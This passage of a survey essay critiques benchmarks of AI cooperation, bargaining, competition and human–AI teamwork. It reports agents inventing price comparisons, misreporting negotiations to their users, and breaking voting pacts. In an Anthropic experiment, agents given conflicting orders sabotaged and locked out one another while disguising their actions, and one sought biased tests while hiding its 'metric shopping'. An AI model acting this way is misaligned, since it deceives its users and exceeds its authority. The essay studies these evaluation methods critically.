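A third measure, deviation ratings, ranks models by treating the choice of model as a game. Adding a near-copy of a model to the test doesn't change these ratings, though it can change a simple average. This is useful in a pool with two versions of Gemini.

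None of these measures shows how evenly the gains were shared. In the public goods game with contracts, players averaged 1.44 points out of a possible 1.5, but Claude averaged only 0.85 (standard error 0.62), less than the 1 point it would have had if everyone had defected. Qwen averaged 1.78 (standard error 0.29), more than the 1.5 each player gets under full cooperation. A player can get that much through contract payments, or by keeping its point while the other two contribute. Claude's and Qwen's averages are imprecise, but the group average would be the same however the players divided the points.

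#### When the co-players change

Cooperation fell by about half or more when models met a new partner each round instead of the same one. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, all models except the two Gemini models defected in 50% to 100% of first rounds, before anyone had a record. Models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. They may have had trouble interpreting the records, since giving them more information lowered the scores.

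Another result is consistent with this. In the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler records, the average payoff fell from 1.54 to 1.32 as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%, even though a higher chance of future rounds should make a good reputation more valuable.

This is weak evidence against reputation systems in general. Tewolde notes in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that CoopEval tested only one or two versions of each mechanism, and that its reputation systems gave agents no way to agree on how to judge a record. Its contract and mediation mechanisms did include a proposal and a vote.

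### Telling agents how similar they are

Two copies of one model will usually make the same choice. An agent that knows this might reason that if it cooperates, its partner probably will too. Philosophers disagree about this argument, because the agent's choice is evidence of its partner's choice but doesn't cause it.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) turned the argument into a calculation. Suppose both players plan to defect, and one considers cooperating instead. That player would get 2 points if the other also switched and 0 if not. If the other would switch with probability b, the expected payoff from cooperating is 2b, which is more than the 1 point from mutual defection when b is above 0.5.

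They then told nine models how similar they were to the other player, varying the stated figure from 0% to 100%. Six of the models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, becoming fully cooperative between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, even 100%, usually reasoning that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, but defected again at higher levels. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected at every level.

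A signal can raise cooperation without giving agents a good reason to cooperate. When the researchers told the models the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini and Claude still responded to it. DeepSeek and Gemma 4 31B mostly recognised it as noise, but they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the meaningless score was 100%. A dishonest partner could exploit this by inventing a high score.

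Similarity scores based on real comparisons gave mixed results. Models earned about 0.73 on CoopEval's scale when the researchers calculated similarity from answers to moral questions, but only 0.02 when the researchers used answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions on which the models often disagreed. When the models read each other's exam answers and explanations and judged their similarity themselves, they rated it much higher and earned 0.62.

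Kundu and colleagues rank the best similarity signals alongside contracts and above mediation, but they compare scores from the prisoner's dilemma alone with CoopEval's averages over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma column above, repetition, mediation and contracts score 0.77 to 0.84. The 0.73 falls below all three, and the best signal, at 0.80, beats only repetition. The two studies also used different models.

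### Whether a cooperative minority changes a group

In the games described so far, each agent decides for itself. In the Red-Black Game, two teams of five discuss each move and then vote. Both teams gain 3 points if both cooperate and lose 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. The game has ten rounds, and payoffs are multiplied by 3, 5 and 10 in rounds 5, 8 and 10, which makes late defection tempting.

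Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, trained a copy of the small model Qwen3-14B on persuasive arguments for cooperation and placed this "seed" among four ordinary copies. The cooperation rate among the five agents rose from 24.8% to 62.2%. With five seeds, it was 95.6%.

Part of the 37-point rise comes from the seed's own vote rather than from persuasion. If ordinary agents voted independently, each would have to favour cooperation about 36% of the time to produce the team's 24.8% rate. Replacing one of them with a certain vote for cooperation would raise that rate to about 45% without any argument. In a similar test, the seed could state its vote but not argue for it, and the rate was 38%. A control agent trained on general reasoning produced a rate of 41%. The arguments therefore probably added about 20 points, which is still a large effect for one agent in five.

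The effect also depended on the story around the game. In a separate set of five runs, one seed raised cooperation from 38% to 80% when the teams were requesting computer chips, but only from 32% to 36% when they were setting tariffs. The effect was stronger in teams of 10 or 15, where one seed raised cooperation to at least 98% in both stories. Some of the change lasted after the researchers replaced three seeds with ordinary agents. Cooperation fell from 100% to 82.5%, although the new members could still see the previous round's result.

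Influence can also reduce cooperation. A seed trained to argue for defection cut cooperation among Llama 3.1 8B agents from 62% to 13%. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026) reports a smaller drop, from 95% to 83%, for GPT-5.5 when some agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma persistently defected. That rate includes the defectors' own moves, which may account for part of the drop. Reporting the other agents' cooperation rate separately would show whether their behavior changed.

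A high cooperation rate in the Red-Black Game also doesn't show whether a team can be exploited. Hsing and colleagues removed retaliatory reasoning from the seed's training data, so it may persuade its team to keep cooperating with opponents who defect. The team would lose 60 points that way in the last round alone. Training an opponent against the seeded team, as Piche and colleagues did with their agents, would show how large this risk is.

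### From one-shot defection to "uncooperative"

Without a mechanism, all the models in CoopEval except GPT-4o defected almost every time. CoopEval prompted each model to maximise its own total points, which defecting does in a one-shot dilemma, so these results don't show that the models are uncooperative. A model that cooperated would have ignored its instructions or misread the payoffs.

GPT-4o's cooperation is no better evidence of goodwill. It cooperated about half the time in three of the four games, but in its explanations it sometimes identified the action with the higher payoff and still chose at random to stay unpredictable.

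The same models with the same selfish objective went from 0.07 to 0.80 once contracts made it in their interest to cooperate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash defected in CoopEval's one-shot games but cooperated in about 70% and 57% of their moves, respectively, in Affonso's repeated games. One-shot defection is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do when it expects to meet its partner again.

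The final round of a game with a known length is more revealing, because nobody can punish a defection afterward. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from over 54% in round 9 to zero in round 10, the final round, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the final round. The Claude result could reflect a preference for cooperation or a failure to think ahead to the end of the game. Each of these newer models played only one trial per combination of game and opponent.

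Testing the inference properly requires varying the goal while keeping the payoffs fixed. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) does this with three prompts, which tell the model to maximise its score, to do so as cooperatively as possible, or to do so while misleading its opponent if that helps. A fourth prompt with no goal would be useful, since it comes closest to showing the model's default behaviour. The story that frames the game also needs to vary. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that describing a game as sharing between friends instead of business raises cooperation by about 31 percentage points, though it calculated this figure from published rates and ran no new games.

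Stronger evidence of uncooperativeness comes from settings where neither the instructions nor the payoffs favour withholding cooperation. In one such setting, the information-sharing test by Yadav and colleagues, o3 still mostly failed to share.

One-shot defection is still worth measuring because many owners will tell their agents to get the best deal for them. If such an agent meets a stranger only once, with no contract and no record to protect, CoopEval's result without a mechanism is a reasonable first guess at what it will do.

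## Testing agents that bargain, compete or receive conflicting orders

An agent told to get the best deal for its owner often faces another agent told to do the same for someone else. Bargainers usually know only their own side's limits and can settle on many different terms, whereas CoopEval's players knew every payoff and had only a few possible moves. A tester who sets both sides' limits can still work out how well each did.

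### Scoring a price between two limits

Suppose a buyer will pay at most $100 for a desk and the seller will accept no less than $60. Negotiation theorists call these limits reservation prices, and the range between them the zone of possible agreement. Any price in the zone leaves both sides at least as well off as no deal. If the seller's limit were $110, the zone would not exist and the agents should not make a deal.

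Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, score a buyer by the share of the zone that it captures:

- buyer's share = (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit)

| Result | Buyer's score | Seller's score |
|---|---|---|
| Deal at $60 | 1 | 0 |
| Deal at $70 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Deal at $100 | 0 | 1 |
| Deal at $110 | 0 | 1 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 |

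At $70, for example, the buyer gets (100 − 70) / (100 − 60) = 0.75. At $110 the formula gives −0.25, but Hua and colleagues count any score below 0 as 0 and any score above 1 as 1. The buyer therefore scores 0 in each of the last three rows, although paying $110 leaves it $10 worse off than no deal, so it's worth counting deals outside the limits separately. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, more capable models captured more of the available gains and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no contract.

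A bargaining score also needs a baseline, because the opening offer may already be good. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), agents run a simulated business for a year, and an agent that accepts every supplier's first quote scores 0.50. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 0.811, and Kimi K2.6 the lowest, 0.596. Bargaining could add at most 0.50 to that baseline, and Claude gained 62% of this (0.311 / 0.5) and Kimi 19%. The scores exclude the 10.9% of negotiations that a model opened and never returned to.

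### SocialReasoning-Bench: outcome and diligence

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, published in May 2026, tests agents on buying a product and scheduling a meeting. In the marketplace task, the seller's opening price is always above the buyer's limit, so accepting it scores 0 rather than 0.50. In the calendar task, the other side's opening request always clashes with an existing appointment. At least three slots are free for both sides, but any slot that is better for one side is worse for the other, unlike in the example of Ana and Ben, who could both gain by meeting on Wednesday.

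The first score, outcome optimality, is the share of the available value that the agent gets for its user. The second, due diligence, compares each decision with what a fixed set of rules for a "reasonable agent" would have done at that point. Those rules are to gather information before acting, open with a favourable position, and give ground only after trying better options. The diligence score is the share of decisions that match. Microsoft splits both scores at 0.5:

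| | Diligence below 0.5 | Diligence 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome 0.5 or above** | Lucky | Robust |
| **Outcome below 0.5** | Negligent | Ineffective |

The four models tested (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) nearly always closed a deal in the marketplace, but their outcome scores were at or near 0. The second score separates negligent failures from ineffective ones. GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of tasks, while the other three were ineffective in about 90% because they haggled but still paid almost their limit.

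Three models followed most of the recommended steps and still conceded nearly everything, so high diligence is weak evidence of bargaining skill. Running the "reasonable agent" against the same seller would show whether and how much those steps improve the outcome. Instructing the models to consult every source and push for the user's best outcome raised GPT-5.4's outcome score by 0.21 in the calendar task and 0.12 in the marketplace, but barely affected GPT-4.1.

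Agents did better on the calendar tasks, where Gemini was robust in 90% of tasks and GPT-4.1 in 63%. Microsoft also reports that agents averaged below the midpoint on these tasks. Both results can only just be true of Gemini, because scoring 0.5 or more in 90% of tasks gives an average of at least 0.45. The figures may come from different prompts.

#### The same model with other opponents

Three months later, Hua and colleagues adapted the marketplace task and used three opponents instead of one. GPT-4.1, which had scored close to 0 in May, now scored 0.804, and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 0.985. Because GPT-4.1 was the same model in both studies, most of its improvement must come from changes to the test. The May result therefore shows how four models did against one seller, a copy of Gemini 3 Flash, and is poor evidence that language models can't haggle. In both versions, some deal is always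 acceptable to both sides, so neither version tests whether an agent would walk away when it should.

Hua and colleagues also trained a small model with 4 billion parameters, which raised its marketplace score from 0.174 to 0.838. Before training, its average opening offer was 96% of its limit, and it revealed the limit or the user's budget in 62% of its opening messages. After training, the average offer fell to 36% of the limit, and the model almost never revealed either figure.

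The small model learned some dishonest tactics. In a similar task based on Craigslist listings, the share of its messages that cited market prices or comparable goods rose from 3.7% to 29.6% after it trained on example negotiations. The task gives buyers no such information, so the model made up some of these comparisons. The price formula scores a discount won this way the same as an honest one.

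#### When the user is there

In most bargaining tests, the agent receives the user's wishes in its instructions and then negotiates without consulting the user. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares this setup with one in which the agent could consult a user, played by another model, and needed the user's consent to close a deal. The study covered 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models.

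Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. The gain was 36% in a game about the price of one item and 26% in one about splitting $100, but there was no clear gain in two games about dividing several kinds of goods. Agents also presented preferences as ultimatums more often. One user described a figure as a target and "not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable.

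A judge model found misconduct towards the other side in 5.5% of negotiations where the agent had a user and 2.6% where it didn't. These figures probably include honest mistakes, because the largest category is inaccurate statements about the negotiation. In one such case, an agent said an offer had risen by $1,000 when it had risen by $200. The judge also found misconduct towards the user, mostly misreporting of the negotiation, in 14.3% of negotiations where the agent had one. This rate has no equivalent for agents without a user, because they have nobody to misreport to. It averages results from very different models, ranging from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

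Misconduct was almost uncorrelated with an agent's earnings. When the simulated user replied only "I'll leave it to you", the extra earnings disappeared, but agents still misled the user in 8.6% of negotiations. A tester who records only prices, or who leaves the user out, will miss this misconduct.

### Project Deal: real goods and unequal agents

In December 2025, Anthropic let agents trade its employees' belongings, an experiment it described in *Project Deal* (April 2026). Claude interviewed 69 volunteers for less than ten minutes each about what they would sell and wanted to buy, their prices and their preferred negotiating style. Each volunteer had a $100 budget. Their agents then posted offers and haggled in a Slack channel without consulting them again.

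Four copies of the market ran in parallel. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two of them, and in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the four, an all-Opus market, was real, and volunteers didn't know which until they had completed a survey. Agents in the real market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to exchange the goods.

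The random assignment makes the comparison between models fairly strong. The same person's agent closed about two more deals when it ran on Opus than when it ran on Haiku. For the same item sold in different markets, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. Each difference is about an eighth of the mean price of $20.05. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

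Comparing prices for the same item doesn't require knowing every buyer's limit. Some bias remains because the agents chose which deals to make. Anthropic notes that this could overstate the effect if Opus also found better opportunities. The gap of about 7 percentage points between Opus and Haiku sellers' chances of selling an item wasn't statistically significant.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews, and these higher asking prices explained nearly all the difference. Comparing only final prices would have made the instruction look effective.

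#### Whether people noticed

Volunteers rated the deals' fairness on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. An average close to the midpoint of 4 could mean that people thought most deals were fair, or that deals unfair in opposite directions cancelled out. The average distance from 4 would distinguish the two.

Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. This difference could be chance, but the group is too small to rule out a moderate preference for Opus. Project Deal is good evidence that the weaker model got worse prices, but only suggestive evidence that people wouldn't notice. All the volunteers worked at Anthropic, and both models are now old.

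Price measures also say nothing about whether anyone wanted the goods. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had.

### Agent Island: winning votes

Unlike a bargain, from which both sides can gain, a contest may have only one winner. In *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), seven models with anonymous names play a game modelled on the television show *Survivor*. In each of five rounds, every player chooses another for a private talk, addresses the whole group, and then votes to eliminate someone. The five eliminated players choose the winner from the last two. A player therefore needs to get rid of rivals without making enemies of them.

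Elo ratings, which the Concordia Contest used, predict the result of a match between two players. Murphy uses a related method for larger groups, the Plackett–Luce model:

- chance of winning = own skill / sum of all seven players' skills

Across 999 games with 49 models, GPT-5.5 had an estimated skill of 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 with 3.10 and GPT-5.3-Codex with 2.86. Only the ratios between these numbers matter. Against six players with a skill of 1, GPT-5.5 would win 5.64 / (5.64 + 6) = 48% of games. It actually won 68 of its 152 games (45%), compared with the 14% expected if all seven players were equally likely to win.

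Luck affects single games because opponents and tie-breaks are random, but it can't plausibly explain GPT-5.5's lead. The estimated probability that GPT-5.5 is more skilled than GPT-5.2 is 99.8%. The order of second and third place is much less certain, with a probability of 66%. Measuring skill takes more games when only the winner is recorded, because finishing second counts the same as being eliminated first. Using the full order of elimination would provide more information per game.

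#### Friendly juries and broken pacts

The winner also depends on who sits on the jury. In finals between models from two different companies, jurors were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own company, even though the names were hidden. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists and too small to distinguish from zero for Anthropic finalists. Some of the OpenAI models' success may therefore come from jurors that favoured them. Murphy acknowledges that this result calls into question the scoring formula's assumption that a model's skill stays the same whoever else is playing. Excluding the votes of jurors from either finalist's company would show how much this favouritism affects the ranking.

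The ranking doesn't distinguish honest persuasion from deceit. In one published game, a player labelled QSZX wrote that it had agreed with PXBB not to vote against each other in the third round, and QSZX kept the agreement. PXBB voted against QSZX, which was eliminated with three of the five votes against it. PXBB later told the jury that it had played the most transparent game, and it won. It had described its pacts as "guardrails" rather than a voting bloc, so the two players may have understood the agreement differently.

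Agent Island's logs contain the private talks as well as the votes, so a tester could count broken promises and check whether players who broke more of them won more often. Without that count, a high rating shows that a model is good at getting votes in this game, but not how it gets them. The models also received no reward for winning, so the stakes were low.

### Market-Bench: staying in business

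*Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses profit instead of votes. Twenty models each run a shop and start with 22,500 in cash. In each of six steps, they bid against one another for limited stock, then set prices and write a slogan. Simulated buyers are more likely to notice a shop whose slogan resembles a hidden description of their tastes. They buy from the cheapest shop they have noticed that still has the item.

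| Model | Average profit over 10 runs | Demand it could supply | Order stability (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **36,589** | 22% | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26,104 | 19% | 0.82 |
| o3 | 13,368 | **42%** | **1.00** |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10,619 | 10% | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0 | 0% | 0.80 |

A few shops made large gains, while many stayed near their starting cash. Zheng and colleagues call this "winner-take-most", though the top four shops' combined share rose only from 23% to 33%.

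No shop could go bankrupt in these runs. Bankruptcy required cash to fall below zero, but the program rejected any bid that a shop couldn't afford, and holding unsold stock was free. The results therefore show which models made money, but not which would have survived in a harsher market.

Profit depended mainly on getting stock. It had a correlation of 0.88 with the share of demand that a shop could supply, but only 0.16 with how well the shop's slogan matched buyers' tastes. Some of the first correlation is inevitable, because a shop has to sell goods to earn anything. o3 supplied the largest share of demand but earned about a third as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a lower profit margin, so buying stock well and selling it well are partly separate skills.

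Qwen3 30B-A3B earned nothing because it never made a valid bid. It failed to follow the required format, so its earnings are a poor measure of its business ability. It still scored 0.80 for order stability, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, because orders fluctuate little in a shop that hardly trades. Zheng and colleagues warn that such scores mean little without a measure of activity.

Luck can have a lasting effect in this market, because a shop that wins stock early has more cash for later auctions. Averaging ten runs reduces the problem. Giving all twenty shops the same model would help show how much their profits vary by chance.

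The shops had less opportunity to gain from deceit than agents did in Agent Island. Nothing checks whether a slogan is true, so a shop can call itself ethical without selling different goods, but slogans had little connection with profit. The shops also can't agree on prices privately, unlike the agents in Vending-Bench Arena.

### Three agents with conflicting orders

A contest makes rivalry clear from the start, but an agent at work may detect rivals only when something keeps undoing its changes. In an August 2026 experiment based on behaviour it had seen in real use, Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one Python program, each in a different language. None of the copies had any information about the others. The program could end up in only one language, so at most one copy could carry out its instruction. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up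 to four hours.

All the models quickly concluded that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They started to protect their own work and sabotage the others', by blocking access, disrupting one another's programs and disguising what they were doing. Anthropic sorts the endings into four groups:

| Ending | What happened | What became of the three instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out | One can go ahead, two are blocked |
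| Passivity | All but one agent gave up | One can go ahead, two are dropped |
| Truce | All agreed to stop or to settle it some other way | Depends on the agreement |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going on at the end | None is secure |

With Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 episodes (98%) ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, with dozens unsettled for each model. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly reached a settlement within two hours.

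The 98% counts only how episodes ended, and the agents may have done a lot of damage first. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then reversed what it had done and agreed to a truce. Anthropic notes that the Mythos models often locked others out before resolving the conflict, and that more capable models can take forceful action faster. A tester should therefore record whether any agent used force at any point, as well as how the episode ended.

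The three agents were also copies of the same model, which tend to reason alike and may find it easier to agree. A test with different models would show whether the truces depend on this. It would also be useful to tell the agents at the start that their instructions conflict. If the sabotage then disappeared, its main cause would be the agents' mistaken belief that the others were hostile.

#### Whether a truce is a success

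Measuring task completion can't answer this question. The agents complete one of the three instructions whether one forces its language on the others, the others give way, or all three call a truce and pick one language. If they agree to stop instead, they complete none, but all three users may prefer that to a broken program.

In many of the truces, the agents removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. That should count as a success even though no program was finished, because none of the agents had the authority to choose between the users, and asking left the choice to people who might have it.

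Several Mythos 5 episodes are harder to judge because the agents held a contest to see which language made the program run fastest, and the losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. In one episode, the agent assigned Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". Rust won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript handed over the program.

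This was much better than sabotage, and speed is a sensible reason to choose a language. But nobody asked the users, who might have cared more about which language their staff could maintain. The losing agents also accepted terms that an interested party had helped to write, which would count as poor bargaining on SocialReasoning-Bench. If the three users belonged to one company, it might be happy with the result, but if they were rivals, two of them would have lost something their agents had no permission to concede.

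A single "truce" category combines these cases, so it would be more informative to score separately whether the agents used force, whether they repaired the damage, and whether each told its user before giving up the instruction. An agent that stops and reports would pass all three, while one that quietly concedes after a fair contest would fail the last.

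## Measuring teams of people and AI agents

A study of a person working with an AI agent needs two solo baselines, one for the person and one for the agent. CooperBench needed only one because it paired identical agents. A pair of people is a useful third baseline for an employer choosing between an AI partner and another colleague.

| Compare the person–AI team with | What the difference shows |
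|---|---|
| The person alone | Whether the AI helps the person |
| The AI alone | Whether the person improves on the AI |
| The better of the two alone | Whether the team has complementarity |
| Two people | Whether the AI can stand in for a colleague |

Suppose a doctor reads 100 scans and gets 70 right, an AI gets 85 right, and the two together get 80 right. A study that tested only the doctor and the team would correctly report a gain of 10 percentage points. The hospital would learn that involving the doctor lowered accuracy by 5 points only if the study also tested the AI alone.

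Older research found the same pattern on average. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments, and as Ju and Aral (2026) note in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, people working with AI did better on average than people alone. But they did somewhat worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Teams tended to outperform both when the person was the stronger partner, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Most of the experiments tested AI advice on decisions, with systems that predate today's agents, so these averages are now mainly of historical interest.

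*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed the same studies, looking at whether participants received feedback or practice, which could teach them when to trust the AI. Participants typically had only one session, so the averages may understate what people can do with an AI they know well.

### When a team can beat both of its members

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) work out formal conditions for complementarity, which they call synergy. They consider decisions with two possible answers, such as whether a scan shows a disease. For each case, they record whether the person's own judgement, the AI's judgement and the final decision were right.

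A common assumption is that the team keeps any answer the person and the AI agree on, so the result depends entirely on the cases where they disagree. In the table, the doctor and the AI from the earlier example work together in two ways.

| Who is right alone | Scans | Hesitant team gets right | Skilled team gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the doctor | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Only the AI | 25 | 16 | 21 |
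| Neither | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | 100 | **80** | **88** |

If three digits show whether the person, the AI and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0), Campagner and colleagues' definition reduces to two conditions:

- to beat the AI: P(101) > P(010)
- to beat the person: P(011) > P(100)

To meet the first condition, the person must correct the AI's mistakes more often than the team rejects the AI's right answers. The hesitant team corrects 4 mistakes but rejects 9 right answers (25 − 16), so it does worse than the AI. The skilled team corrects 7 and rejects 4, so it does better. Both teams meet the second condition, because they gain more by adopting the AI's right answers than they lose by abandoning the doctor's.

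A person and an AI can both be highly accurate and still not achieve complementarity. If the doctor were also wrong on all 15 scans that the AI gets wrong, the doctor couldn't correct any of them, and the team could never beat the AI. Campagner and colleagues find that complementarity can survive even some automation bias (accepting wrong AI advice) if the person and the AI tend to make different mistakes. They also cite earlier work showing that a fixed rule based only on each side's overall accuracy generally can't produce complementarity, so somebody has to judge which side to trust in each case.

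In seven clinical case studies, researchers found what they call a dominance trap, in which people stop correcting an AI that is much better than they are. A team can also lose its complementarity without getting any worse at working together. Suppose the AI improves to 95 right answers, and only the doctor is right on 3 scans and only the AI on 28. If the skilled team resolves disagreements as well as before, it gets about 93 right, which is more than its earlier 88 but less than the AI's 95. A result for one model may therefore not hold for its successor.

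This method requires a tester to record the person's answer before showing them the AI's. That is easy for a diagnosis but hard for shared writing, where there may never be two separate answers to compare. The assumption about agreement also suits some tasks better than others, because two people, or a person and an AI, may each start with a wrong answer and reach a right one through discussion.

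### Making advertisements with a person or an AI

In October 2024, Ju and Aral randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements with either another person or an AI agent based on GPT-4o. Each team had 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as it could for a think tank's annual report, with a chance of prizes for quantity and quality. The agent saw the same workspace as its human partner and could send messages, edit text, and choose or generate images, but it couldn't submit an advertisement. The researchers didn't tell people whether their partner was an AI until afterwards, but 94.5% of those with an AI partner recognised it.

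The teams made 11,024 advertisements. A separate group of 1,168 people rated the ads' text and images from 1 to 7. The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they were shown to users about 5 million times.

| Outcome | Person with AI, compared with two people |
|---|---|
| Advertisements per worker | 50% more |
| Rated text quality | 0.32 points higher |
| Rated image quality | 0.14 points lower |
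| Rated likelihood of clicking | No significant difference |
| Variety of the text | Lower |
| Messages sent per person | 56% more |
| Direct edits to the text | 73% fewer |
| Share of text work left to the partner | 58%, against 50% |
| Click rate, cost per click and reading time on X | No significant difference |

Random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute these differences to the type of partner. The study used a 2024 model, and newer models may give different results, especially for images.

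The 50% gain is per worker, so a human–AI team still produced about a quarter less than a human pair in the same time, using half as many people. For example, if each person in a human pair makes 2 advertisements, the pair makes 4, while a person with an AI makes 3. An employer with a fixed wage bill might prefer the AI, but one with a deadline and plenty of staff might not.

The experiment also had no one working alone, a limitation Ju and Aral acknowledge. Both members of a human pair had to confirm each submission, while a person with an AI had no human partner to wait for, so some of the gain may come from avoiding that step. If people working alone had submitted as many advertisements as people with an AI, the AI would have added nothing to the quantity. The study is good evidence that the AI could partly stand in for a colleague, but it can't show complementarity, because it tested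 neither people nor the AI alone.

The researchers measured variety by converting each advertisement's text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculating its distance from the average for that type of team. With an AI partner, the distance was 0.094 smaller than the baseline of about 0.30. Raters judging one advertisement at a time wouldn't notice this loss of variety, but a company that wanted to try many different ideas would.

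#### The results on X

Ju and Aral argue that better text improved results on X even though there was no overall difference. A text rating one point higher was associated with a click rate about 3.5% higher and a reading time about 5.5% longer. Since the AI raised text ratings by only a third of a point, they estimate that the better text raised clicks by about 1% and reading time by about 2%. The average click rate was 0.14%, so a 1% rise means about 14 extra clicks per million impressions. The link with reading time was no longer significant when they gave more weight to advertisements with more views.

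Each extra point in an image's rating went with a cost per click about $0.18 lower, compared with an average of $7.53, but this result wasn't statistically significant at the 5% level. The abstract still lists it as a benefit of the human pairs' images. A bigger problem is that the researchers didn't randomise the quality of the text or images, so people may have clicked on well-written advertisements for other reasons, such as a more interesting subject.

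#### How people worked with the AI

The same problem affects the advice that managers might take from this study. Ju and Aral assigned partners at random but let participants choose how to work. Having an AI partner caused people to send a larger share of messages about the task and fewer social ones. Among people with an AI, those who wrote more about the task also made more and better advertisements. The paper's abstract says this communication "produced" the improvement, but its discussion of limitations calls the links correlational. People who are comfortable with AI may write more direct instructions and also make better advertisements for other reasons.

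The link with quantity is also small. According to the study's coefficients, a person whose messages to the AI were 10 percentage points more task-oriented submitted about 0.05 more advertisements. Telling a random half of the participants to give direct instructions would test whether this style helps.

Delegating more of the writing to the AI was associated with higher text ratings but also with submitting fewer and less varied advertisements. The measure of delegation is approximate because the researchers counted any sudden addition of more than 10 characters as the AI's work, so a sentence that a person pasted in could count as delegation.

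### Separating ability alone from ability with AI

Averages also hide differences between people. Someone who solves problems well alone may be bad at getting help from an AI, or the reverse. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) estimates the two abilities separately, using data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without AI.

They use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. This matters when people answer different questions, because a score of 60% on hard ones may reflect more ability than 80% on easy ones. A simplified version of the model is:

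- alone: ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − d
- with AI: ln(p / (1 − p)) = κ + a − d

Here p is the chance of a right answer, θ is the person's ability when working alone, κ is their ability to work with an AI, a is the AI's ability and d is the difficulty of the question. A value of 0 on the left side means a 50% chance, and a value of 1 means 73%. In an invented example, two people answer a question of difficulty 1 with an AI of ability 1.

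| Person | θ | κ | Chance alone | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 1 | 0.5 | **50%** | 62% |
| Omar | 0 | 1 | 27% | **73%** |

Lena is better alone and Omar is better with the AI, which a model with only one ability per person couldn't represent. In the real data, a model with two abilities per person predicted results better than a model with one. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) reports an improvement of 50.9 on a standard scale of predictive accuracy, with a standard error of 10.2, so it is unlikely to be chance.

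People who were better at working out what others know and think, a skill called theory of mind, did better when working with the AI but not when working alone. Riedl and Weidmann suggest that this skill helps people judge what the AI knows and explain what they need. They also find that moment-to-moment changes in a person's perspective-taking affect the quality of the AI's replies. This makes it less likely that the result only reflects stable differences between people, such as education.

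Working with GPT-4o raised scores by 29 percentage points, and working with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B raised them by 23. People with lower ability gained the most, though people with higher ability still had the best results. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but they measure them against the person working alone. By that standard, the hesitant doctor and AI in the earlier example would also show synergy, even though they did worse than the AI alone.

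Questions that the AI couldn't solve alone provide better evidence. People still did better on these with the AI than without it, and those who improved most on them also tended to improve most on the questions that the AI could solve. Riedl and Rosas argue that people therefore did more than copy the AI's answers, and interpret the result as informational synergy (information available only from the person and the AI together).

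The gain could have two other explanations. People sometimes correct their own mistakes on a second attempt, and an AI that fails a question in a solo test may get it right when someone words it differently. Giving some people a second attempt without the AI, and giving the AI several attempts with varied wording, would show how much of the gain remains after accounting for these effects.

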